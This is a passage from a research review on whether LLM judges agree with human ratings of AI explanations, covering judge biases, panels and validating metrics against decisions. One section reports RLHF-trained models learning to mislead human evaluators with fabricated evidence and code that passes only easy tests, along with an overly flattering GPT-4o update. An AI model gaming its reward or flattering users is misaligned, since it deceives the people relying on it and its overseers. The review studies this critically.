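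People and automated judges disagreed most about scrutability, which is whether an explanation would help someone notice a wrong recommendation. People gave it the highest average of the six qualities, 3.78, while the judges' average over all 18 prompts was below 3. People who rated an explanation high on other qualities also tended to rate it high for scrutability, but the judges' scrutability scores did not follow their other scores in this way. Low agreement with people does not always mean the judge is at fault. Here the judges' approach may be more sensible, since a pleasant explanation does not necessarily expose errors.

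### Studies that found weaker agreement

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, found no significant correlation between automated judges' scores and human ratings. They studied whether quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, makes its explanations worse. Forty-eight people rated explanations from 12 versions of Qwen2.5 (three sizes, each uncompressed and compressed in three ways). The raters agreed fairly well with one another, with an α of 0.71 for ordinary explanations, so noise in the human ratings does not obviously explain the lack of correlation.

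The researchers averaged the automated and human scores for each of the 12 versions and correlated the averages. The highest correlation was 0.51 (p = .09), for DeepSeek-R1's ratings of how trustworthy the explanations were. Because there were only 12 versions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with no relationship or a strong one.

Even the 0.51 correlation depends on a single version, a compressed model that received the lowest average trustworthiness rating of the 12 from both people (2.55) and DeepSeek-R1 (4.21). Without it, the correlation becomes −0.25. DeepSeek-R1 barely distinguished between the other 11 versions, giving them averages between 4.73 and 5.00. People's averages for those versions ranged from 2.92 to 3.51.

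The judges were sometimes too harsh. Wang and colleagues also tested counterfactual examples, which are inputs that a model edits slightly to change its own answer. People gave these an average of 3.35 for trustworthiness, but GPT-OSS-120B gave them 1.79. Lowering all of a judge's scores to correct its leniency on ordinary explanations would make its scores for counterfactual examples even less accurate.

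Agreement can also look high when there is little to disagree about. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had 12 people with a software background judge 24 explanations of why a program had failed a test. They saw a short description of the real cause and passed or failed each explanation on four criteria. Three LLM judges did the same. The table gives the LLM judges' average pass rates and their agreement with individual people, with kappas calculated from each judge's figures.

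| Criterion | People's pass rate | Judges' pass rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Suggests what to do next | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | −0.01 to 0.07 |

The kappas don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. A program that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time on the four criteria, more often than the average judge did on each. One judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, did pass every explanation for suggesting what to do next, so its 90.3% agreement on that criterion is just the share of explanations that people passed.

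The low kappas don't show that the judges are bad either. On the first three criteria, the figures for how evenly people's votes split imply that each of the 24 explanations was passed by at least half of the people. The test therefore had no explanation that most people failed, so it couldn't show whether a judge would catch one. A better test would include explanations that name the wrong cause or omit an important step.

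Brevity is different because people often rated explanations as failing on it. They never agreed unanimously about it, and they rated it the hardest criterion to judge. An automated judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual people about two-thirds of the time. The actual automated judges agreed 58% of the time, so disagreement among people explains only part of the shortfall.

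Han and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores and human ratings, but it compared only the average scores of five models and was not significant (p = .28). The five models interpreted what teachers and interviewers meant in 712 excerpts. Claude judged all the interpretations, and people rated 60 of them. The interpretations were not explanations of AI answers, but the task was similar in that a judge had to assess meaning.

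With five models, even a ρ of 0.90 would have an exact p-value of .08, so only identical rankings could have produced a statistically significant result. The judge also scored every model higher than people did, by 0.6 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. This resembles the worked example, except that the judge ranked people's favorite model third.

Of the judge's three main scores, coherence correlated most strongly with people's overall ratings of the models (ρ = .67). But people rated 60 interpretations, and the judge gave 59 of them the top score for coherence. A score that varies so little can't help anyone choose between two interpretations, even if its small differences happen to put the five models' averages in roughly the right order.

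Two examples suggest why the scores differed. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly said they were astonished. Another speaker said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model interpreted as a description of extensive teaching experience. People gave that interpretation 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

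### Why the results differ

The table compares the main result of each study with the unit that the researchers compared.

| Study | Human raters | What the result compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues | 48 online participants | 32 averages from 4 explanations | ρ = 0.69 |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | 216 online participants | 100 explanations | τ = 0.41 for the best judge |
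| Nagarkar and colleagues | Statistics PhD students | Solutions by 5 models to 50 problems | τ = 0.21 to 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | 48 native English speakers | 12 model averages | r = 0.51 for the best judge, not significant |
| Porbeck and colleagues | 12 people with a software background | 288 individual verdicts per criterion | κ = −0.02 to 0.16 |
| Han and colleagues | 4 trained evaluators | 5 model averages | ρ = 0.60, not significant |

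The strong and weak results contradict each other less than they seem to. Correlations of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.69 are similar, and whether each is significant depends largely on how many pairs the researchers counted. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues obtained their low p-value by treating 32 averages as independent, although all of them came from the same 48 people rating four explanations of one customer's predictions.

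Averaging explains much of the rest, because it removes individual quirks and so usually produces higher correlations than single ratings do. Porbeck and colleagues compared judges with individual people and got the lowest agreement. But an average over a whole model or prompt doesn't show whether the judge can recognize an individual bad explanation. A developer can use a correlation between model averages to choose between models, but needs agreement on individual texts to block bad explanations before users see them.

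The evidence is mixed on whether automated scores agree with human ratings more on objective criteria than on subjective ones. Porbeck's judges were much too lenient on brevity, which people found hard to judge, but their kappas were just as low for clear causal explanations. In the study by Nagarkar and colleagues, the judges had the correct solutions and ranked the answers about as well for explanation as for correctness.

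Larger judges tended to match human ratings better in the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, who recommend models with at least 120 billion parameters. But size isn't enough, since DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than that and still gave almost every version of the model being tested in the quantization study near-top marks for its ordinary explanations. The small LLaMA judge did fairly well on statistics problems, perhaps because the researchers had trained it on statistics and gave it the answers.

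A validation of one judge may also not hold for a cheaper one. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated their text-only ratings with two other models. For overall interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of Claude Opus 4.7 but only 0.18 with those of Mistral Small 4, and the correlation between Claude and Mistral was −0.02. Agreement between judges can't replace human ratings. In the quantization study, DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of the trustworthiness of ordinary explanations correlated at 0.86 with each other, but neither model's ratings correlated significantly with people's.

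The effect of human expertise is harder to determine, because none of these studies had experts and non-experts rate the same texts. Wang's participants, who needed no special knowledge, agreed well when they judged short arguments about whether one sentence followed from another. Wardatzky's participants hardly agreed at all, but they had to imagine somebody else's taste in movies, so the task may matter more than training.

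Han and colleagues and Wardatzky and colleagues both suggest using automated judges to screen out weak candidates before people evaluate the rest. In Han's study, the judge and people agreed on the two worst models, which would happen by chance one time in ten. One of the two often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to spot. In the movie study, the same approach would have eliminated the explanations based on the recommender's actual path and kept those with an invented viewing history.

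## Are automated judges swayed by wording as people are?

People and automated judges may give an explanation similar scores because both sets of scores depend on the quality of its content, or because both depend on the same surface features. In the study of movie recommendations, both sets of ratings rose with word count, which suggests that surface features may play a part. Researchers can test this by rewording a text without changing its claims, then having people and LLM judges rate both versions.

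*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of human and automated judges. It described a "beauty bias", a preference for visually appealing text whether or not the text is valid. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper as evidence that misinformation and signs of authority can influence both people and language models. Later studies show that people and models often respond to different cues.

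### Hedged and confident wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how hedged and confident wording affects automated judges, using 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently", and five language models, each given the correct answer for comparison, then marked each answer right or wrong. The table shows how often the judges accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

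| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Confident phrases never raised acceptance by the automated judges. Hedges lowered it by 19 points for GPT-4o and 47 points for the smallest model, but raised it slightly for GPT-4 Turbo.

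Nine people, three for each wording, marked a sample of 100 of these answers. Their marks were correct 87.3% of the time for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. These figures combine right and wrong answers, and on the same basis GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 80%. Three people per wording is a small group, but their 300 judgments are probably enough to rule out a fall that large.

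In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, however, people had no answer key, and their confidence in an answer depended strongly on how sure the model sounded. People may rely on tone mainly when they can't check an answer, whereas GPT-4o marked down hedged answers even when it could check them.

An automated judge that is biased against hedging can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time when neither model hedged. After researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%. The judges tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

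### Length, lists and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to make answers longer, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, or to turn them into lists. For each change, three people compared each of 100 pairs of answers. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the same pairs, as did four reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences and then use to train chatbots.

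The LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also favored length and vagueness much more than people did.

People and reward models both tended to prefer answers with lists. The models disagreed with the majority of people on about 15% of the list pairs, compared with an average of 39.4% across all five changes. The models may have learned this preference from human choices in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time.

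The rewriting sometimes changed the content too. In one example, the longer version of an answer about exercise adds that 30 minutes a day is recommended and that exercise affects cortisol. A judge that prefers this version may be responding to the extra detail rather than the length. The flattery result is easier to interpret because praising the user adds no information about the topic.

More recent results on length are less consistent. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five models tended to mark down answers that were longer only because of padding. When the longer answer was more complete, they chose it in 92% to 100% of pairs. A good judge should treat length this way. Style affected the same models much more than length did.

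### Source labels and citations

Nahar and colleagues found that people were worse than models at judging how logical comments were. They showed 505 people comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Some participants saw the comments labelled as written by a human, some saw them labelled as written by an AI, and others saw no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. The table shows average ratings of how logical the comments were, from 1 to 5.

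| Rater | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| People, no label | about 3.8 | 2.40 |
| People, "written by human" | about 3.8 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 |

The "human" label reduced the gap between people's ratings of sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5. People who saw that label, or one crediting a human with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less carefully. The labels did not significantly change how well the models separated sound comments from fallacious ones.

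When the comments had no label, however, people separated the two kinds more sharply than any of the three models did. On this task, hiding the author's identity from people would help more than replacing them with one of these models.

Labels do sway models in some tasks. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a study in which both people and LLM judges trusted identical content more when it was labeled as human-written. Nahar and colleagues asked the models about logic and confidence but not about trust, so both findings may be right.

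In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested other cues on seven LLM judges, using answers to 4,500 questions. They added notes or citations to the answers, or lightly rewrote them, without changing the facts or logic. Unfavorable changes lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points out of 10 for GPT-4.1, the least affected judge, and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, the most affected. Favorable changes raised scores by at most 0.24 points.

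The detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave unaltered answers an average score of 5.84. A note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the average to 4.28, but a note that most of them liked it also lowered it, to 5.38. Marking the claims as unsupported lowered the average by 0.79 points from 5.84. Adding an academic-style citation made almost no difference (5.86), whereas in the earlier experiment on chatbot citations, even random citations raised people's trust.

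Xu and colleagues also had graduate students compare original and altered answers, and the students rated them almost exactly equal. But the students saw the two versions side by side, while the LLM judges scored each version alone. For most cues, the students could therefore see that the answer itself was identical in both. Someone who saw only the version with the bad reviews might mark it down too, so the experiment doesn't show that people are less susceptible to these cues than LLM judges.

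### Order

LLM judges that compare two texts can also favor one because it comes first or second. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four openly available families compare pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. In 55.4% of the comparisons, the judge changed its choice when the order changed. For Google's Gemma 2, the figure was 78.8%.

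These figures are too high to come from random guessing. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p regardless of the order the answers appear in, and its two choices are independent, it will reverse its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means the judge is responding to position. Overall, the judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

*Judging the Judges*, however, found almost no order bias in its five models. These were different models from those in the other studies, and the difficulty of the comparisons may also matter. Two human raters agreed on only 66.5% of a sample of the pairs that Awuni and colleagues used, so many of those pairs were probably close in quality. Order should matter less when one answer is clearly better. None of these studies varied the order for people, so they don't show whether people are more consistent.

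### Preference for a judge's own family

If a judge often prefers answers from its own model family, those answers may be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Yi judge chose Yi answers 49.7% of the time, while the other three judges chose them 42.1% of the time, so the Yi judge favored its own family even though it chose those answers only about half the time. By this measure, all four judges favored their own families, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. No judge rated its own answers, because the judge and the answering model in each family were different sizes.

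Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. On average, each piece of text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge as text from another family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the estimated effect shrank by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

Other studies find that models favor their own answers. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports this preference in five of six judges, with almost none in Claude Haiku 4.5. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

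Models' preference for their own text is small compared with their shared preference for model-written text. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between product descriptions written by people and by language models. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the calculations use public data.

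In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated feedback written by a language model higher than people did, and rated teaching assistants' feedback lower. Either preference could explain this result. An LLM judge may therefore overrate generated explanations when it compares them with a teacher's, even if the judge and the model that wrote the explanations come from different companies.

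People can also favor text by other humans, but their preference depends on the label. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people had little preference between human and AI text when neither was labeled. When labels were added, they preferred whatever was marked "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Hiding who wrote the text should therefore remove most of this bias in people, but not in a model that responds to the text itself.

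### Automated readers

In these experiments, judges rated texts or chose between them. Lukassen and colleagues instead used LLM judges as stand-ins for readers, giving them tasks that an explanation might help with.

A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use in 60 test weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote an explanation of every forecast, based on the inputs' SHAP values. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way had averaged 4.29 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1. The same two models then did the tasks, with and without the explanations, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave 2,730 judgments in five experiments:

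1. Estimate how far off the forecast was, choosing from four ranges.
2. Do the same task with the real explanation, one written for a different week, or none.
3. Predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same if an input changed.
4. Study five past weeks, with or without explanations, then estimate the error for a new week that had none.
5. Decide whether a forecast was reliable, when the researchers had corrupted some of the inputs.

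| Experiment | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| 2. Real explanation | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| 2. Explanation for another week | 45.0% | 45.8% | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| 3. Effect of a changed input | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| 4. Learning from examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
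| 5. Normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| 5. Corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

In the first four experiments, explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher with the real explanations in three of the four, and the intervals are wide, so a modest benefit remains possible. Both groups also had the SHAP values that the explanations put into words, so the text added little information.

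People's accuracy and confidence were about the same with the explanation for another week as with the real one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. The evidence is suggestive, since the shifts are small and the rise with the wrong week's explanation narrowly missed significance (p = .051). But careful readers should have noticed that this explanation didn't match the numbers, and either done worse or become less confident.

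The fifth experiment had the clearest result. The researchers changed the figures for previous weeks so that electricity use seemed low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. They then reran the forecasts and generated new explanations, which described the forecasts as if they made sense. The judges detected 15% of the unreliable forecasts when they were given an explanation and 30% when they were not.

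With explanations, the judges became more willing to call any forecast reliable, with no clear sign that they became worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. In a signal detection analysis that counts calling a forecast reliable as accepting it, d′ was 1.12 without explanations and 1.09 with them, while c fell from −1.08 to −1.58. The estimate is imprecise, and d′ could have changed by about 0.6 in either direction. Lukassen and colleagues instead describe the result as a reduced ability to flag unreliable predictions.

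That extra willingness could be hard to notice in practice. If one forecast in 20 came from corrupted inputs, explanations would raise the judges' overall accuracy from about 92% to 94%, even though the judges would miss more of the bad forecasts.

These results come from two automated readers, both now old, and are only suggestive about people because no people took part. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would mislead people more than it would automated readers. But people who can't interpret SHAP values might also gain more from having them put into words.

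### Remedies

Developers can adjust scores for length. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval, an automated ranking of chatbots. They fitted a statistical model to the judge's choices, then used it to estimate what the judge would have chosen if the replies had been equally long. AlpacaEval's correlation with a ranking based on people's votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

A longer explanation may deserve its higher score because it includes a necessary step, so correcting scores for length risks removing a deserved advantage. People have biases too, and *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that if the aim is to match people, corrections should be relative to human preferences. Removing the whole effect of length could make a judge agree with people less.

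Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the effect of a simple preference for one position. But if the judge reverses its choice when the order is switched, the comparison becomes a tie, which happened in more than half of Awuni and colleagues' comparisons.

Retraining can also help. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on extra examples in which the padded, flattering or otherwise altered answer was the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell only modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

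Asking a judge to check the facts before scoring seems sensible, but the closest tests used more general instructions. When Xu and colleagues had judges reason step by step first, unfavorable cues still lowered scores much more than favorable ones raised them. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, changing the prompt only partly reduced the effect of hedges. *Judging the Judges* tested 20 combinations of model and remedy. Five gave a significant improvement, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The best remedy differed between models.

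According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), automated judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they aren't given the correct answer, but judges that rely only on a reference answer can reject correct answers that it leaves out. Having the correct answer doesn't remove the effect of tone, since GPT-4o had it when marking down hedged answers. It also can't show whether an explanation is good beyond reaching the right answer.

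A panel of different models should cancel out some individual biases, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

Effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

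Panels can still be worthwhile, since a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but did better than any single judge. Errors were more closely correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

A panel of models from different families can dilute each family's bias toward its own text, but it can't remove a bias that all the models share, such as the one toward model-written text. People's errors overlap less than models' do. Kohli calculated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same three tasks, so adding a few people to a panel may help more than adding another model.

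## How can an explanation metric be tested against usefulness instead of approval?

An LLM judge that agrees with people's ratings can predict approval but may still fail to identify useful explanations, because features such as length can raise ratings without improving anyone's decisions.

### What agreement with ratings leaves open

Suppose people's ratings of explanations depend equally on two unrelated qualities, polish and usefulness, where usefulness means content that helps readers catch errors. A metric that measures only polish will correlate with the ratings at 0.71, and so will usefulness, but the metric's correlation with usefulness will be zero.

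In general, two of the correlations limit the third only to a range:

r(metric, usefulness) = r(metric, ratings) × r(ratings, usefulness) ± √{[1 − r(metric, ratings)²] × [1 − r(ratings, usefulness)²]}

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 between their judge's scores and people's ratings. If those ratings correlate with usefulness at 0.2, the formula gives 0.14 ± 0.71 for the judge's correlation with usefulness, a range of about −0.57 to 0.85. At the bottom of that range, the judge would tend to give higher scores to less useful explanations. The ratings would have to correlate with usefulness at more than 0.72 to guarantee that the judge's correlation with usefulness was positive.

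The range covers all possible correlations between the metric and usefulness, though most of them may be unlikely. If the metric is related to usefulness only through what it shares with the ratings, the correlation is 0.14. The top of the range matters too, because a metric can predict usefulness better than the ratings used to validate it do.

### Do ratings and usefulness go together?

The 0.2 is an assumption, and the real figure probably varies from task to task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings with decisions directly. People saw photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave its answer with either four similar meals as examples or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In a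 separate experiment, people only predicted what the AI would decide, a common substitute for a real decision.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI's decision (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making their own decision (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

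People making real decisions trusted the ingredient lists more, but caught more of the AI's errors when they saw the examples (p = .01). The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

These acceptance rates show that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the examples (d′ = 1.10) than with the lists (d′ = 0.83). But overall accuracy hardly differed, and if the AI had been right more than about 83% of the time, people would have been slightly more accurate with the lists. Preferring the lists was therefore a mistake only if catching errors mattered more than overall accuracy.

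The prediction task also failed to show which kind of explanation would help people catch more errors. People predicted the AI's decisions correctly 64% of the time with both kinds. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's decisions forces people to study an explanation they might otherwise skim. The same concern applies to simulated readers, since a language model processes the whole explanation every time.

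*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared an explanation's plausibility with how well it lets people predict the model's other answers. GPT-4, for example, said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. On general-knowledge questions, predictions based on the explanations matched the models' answers 77% to 84% of the time.

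Across four explanations of the same answer, the correlation between plausibility ratings and the accuracy of these predictions was 0.01. Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't account for this, because two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. But that figure covers only the noise in the ratings. Each explanation's accuracy score came from a handful of yes-or-no questions, and the four methods had similar averages, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect.

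Unlike the simulatability gain, the score also has no baseline, so it credits explanations for answers that readers could have predicted without them.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with step-by-step plans for solving math and trivia questions. People can approve of a plan that doesn't help them, just as they can with an explanation, although a plan doesn't explain an answer. The 126 participants chose which of two plans they expected to help more with each question, then had to use one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers scored each plan by how accurately and quickly people solved the question with it, adjusting for differences in skill.

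The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of the math pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs. The pooled figure is 54%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 59%. Individuals also did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. Only about seven people tried each plan, so the researchers must have misidentified the more helpful plan in some pairs. Those errors pull the percentages toward 50%, but preference was still at best a weak guide to which plan helped more.

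Balepur and colleagues also tested six reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. On the math questions, the reward model that matched people's preferences most often (67%) picked the helpful plan least often (51%), while the one that picked the helpful plan most often (60%) matched preferences only 54% of the time. With 150 pairs, those differences could be due to chance, and on trivia the model that best matched preferences also picked the helpful plan most often. A developer who validated the models only against preferences could not have seen this difference between math and trivia.

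Surface features, such as the number of steps and the overlap with the question's wording, explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences and 37% to 58% of the variation in the models' preferences. The same features explained at most 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped people.

Ratings and usefulness sometimes agree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper on puzzles and law-school questions, reports ratings for three displays on each task. On both tasks, the displays ranked in the same order by how well people said they understood them as by how accurately people answered. Two perfect matches would happen by chance about 3% of the time, though the differences in accuracy on the puzzles were not significant.

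### When approval becomes the training target

Chatbot developers also train models on approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the chatbot learns to earn high scores from a reward model. If the reward model gives polished answers higher scores, the chatbot can raise its score by adding polish, and a correlation between score and usefulness measured before training may no longer hold afterward.

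*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether answers from models were correct, using answers produced before and after RLHF. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge it. In the other, a model wrote programs, and people had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

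| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

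The reward in the programming task would have done well in an ordinary validation. Its correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments. It was also related to correctness, since any program that passes all the tests must pass the two easiest. The model still learned to pass those two tests without solving the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup probably caused much of this. In the passage task, the code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, almost nine in ten no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The chatbot could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could not reward the chatbot for correct answers.

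Researchers who reran part of Wen and colleagues' experiment retrained with a newer model, full passages and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward still didn't rise at the expense of correctness, so the shortened passages alone can't explain the original pattern. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues reply that shortening text is common in such training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators can't check long articles either.

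The criticism makes the study much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The study is still relevant to explanation metrics, because many LLM judges score explanations without the facts needed to check them, just as the reward models did. Training a model on such a judge's scores would recreate the disputed setup. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that weak datasets and experimental designs have led researchers to overinterpret results on deception and sycophancy.

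In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery, and that the update had looked good in most evaluations and in a small trial with users.

### Validating a metric against decisions

To measure whether explanations are useful, a developer should first name the decision they are supposed to improve, because a metric that works for one decision may fail for another. For a homework chatbot, the decision might be whether a student accepts an answer. For a medical tool, it might be whether a doctor orders another test.

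People from the intended audience accept or reject a mixture of right and wrong answers, with each person randomly assigned a type of explanation. They can also rate the explanations, but only after deciding. The developer can then compare how well the ratings and the metric each predict people's decisions.

Some participants should see the answer alone, some a placebic explanation, and some a short explanation padded to the length of a long one. If the metric scores the padded explanation higher than the short original but readers' d′ is no better with it, the metric favors length. If readers do as well with the placebo as with a real explanation, a usefulness metric should score the two about the same.

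The main test is whether the metric predicts d′ across many ways of producing explanations. If readers accept more answers as the score rises but d′ does not change, the metric measures persuasiveness.

This test takes a lot of data. Suppose the true correlation between the metric and d′ is 0.6, the true values of d′ have a standard deviation of 0.2, and people judge 200 right and 200 wrong answers for each type of explanation. Noise would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.5, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 28 types. The 11,200 judgments would cost up to $7,000 at the rates in the exam study, and somewhat more if a few very trusting people skew the results. Different prompts can count as different types, so finding 28 is feasible.

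A developer can first test the metric with planted errors, which takes fewer resources. Because judges can miss false content, as Wardatzky and colleagues found, the developer can take a sound explanation of a correct answer and change one sign or delete one necessary step. The score should fall more than it does after a harmless change, such as replacing "clearly" with "so".

Wrong answers need a different test. The full working for answer B, which shows its sign error, is more useful than a summary that leaves the error out, but a metric that deducts points for visible mistakes would score the summary higher.

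The developer should repeat the validation, perhaps on a smaller scale, when the chatbot, the judge or the audience changes. This is especially important after training a chatbot on the metric, because the chatbot may have learned to produce text that scores well for reasons other than usefulness.

### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether an LLM judge can replace a human rater, which can reduce the number of human labels that researchers need. The test requires at least three people who have labeled the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's ratings are closer than that person's to the ratings of the others. For example, if Ann and Ben give an explanation 4, Cara gives it 2 and the judge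 gives it 5, the judge is closer than Cara to Ann and Ben.

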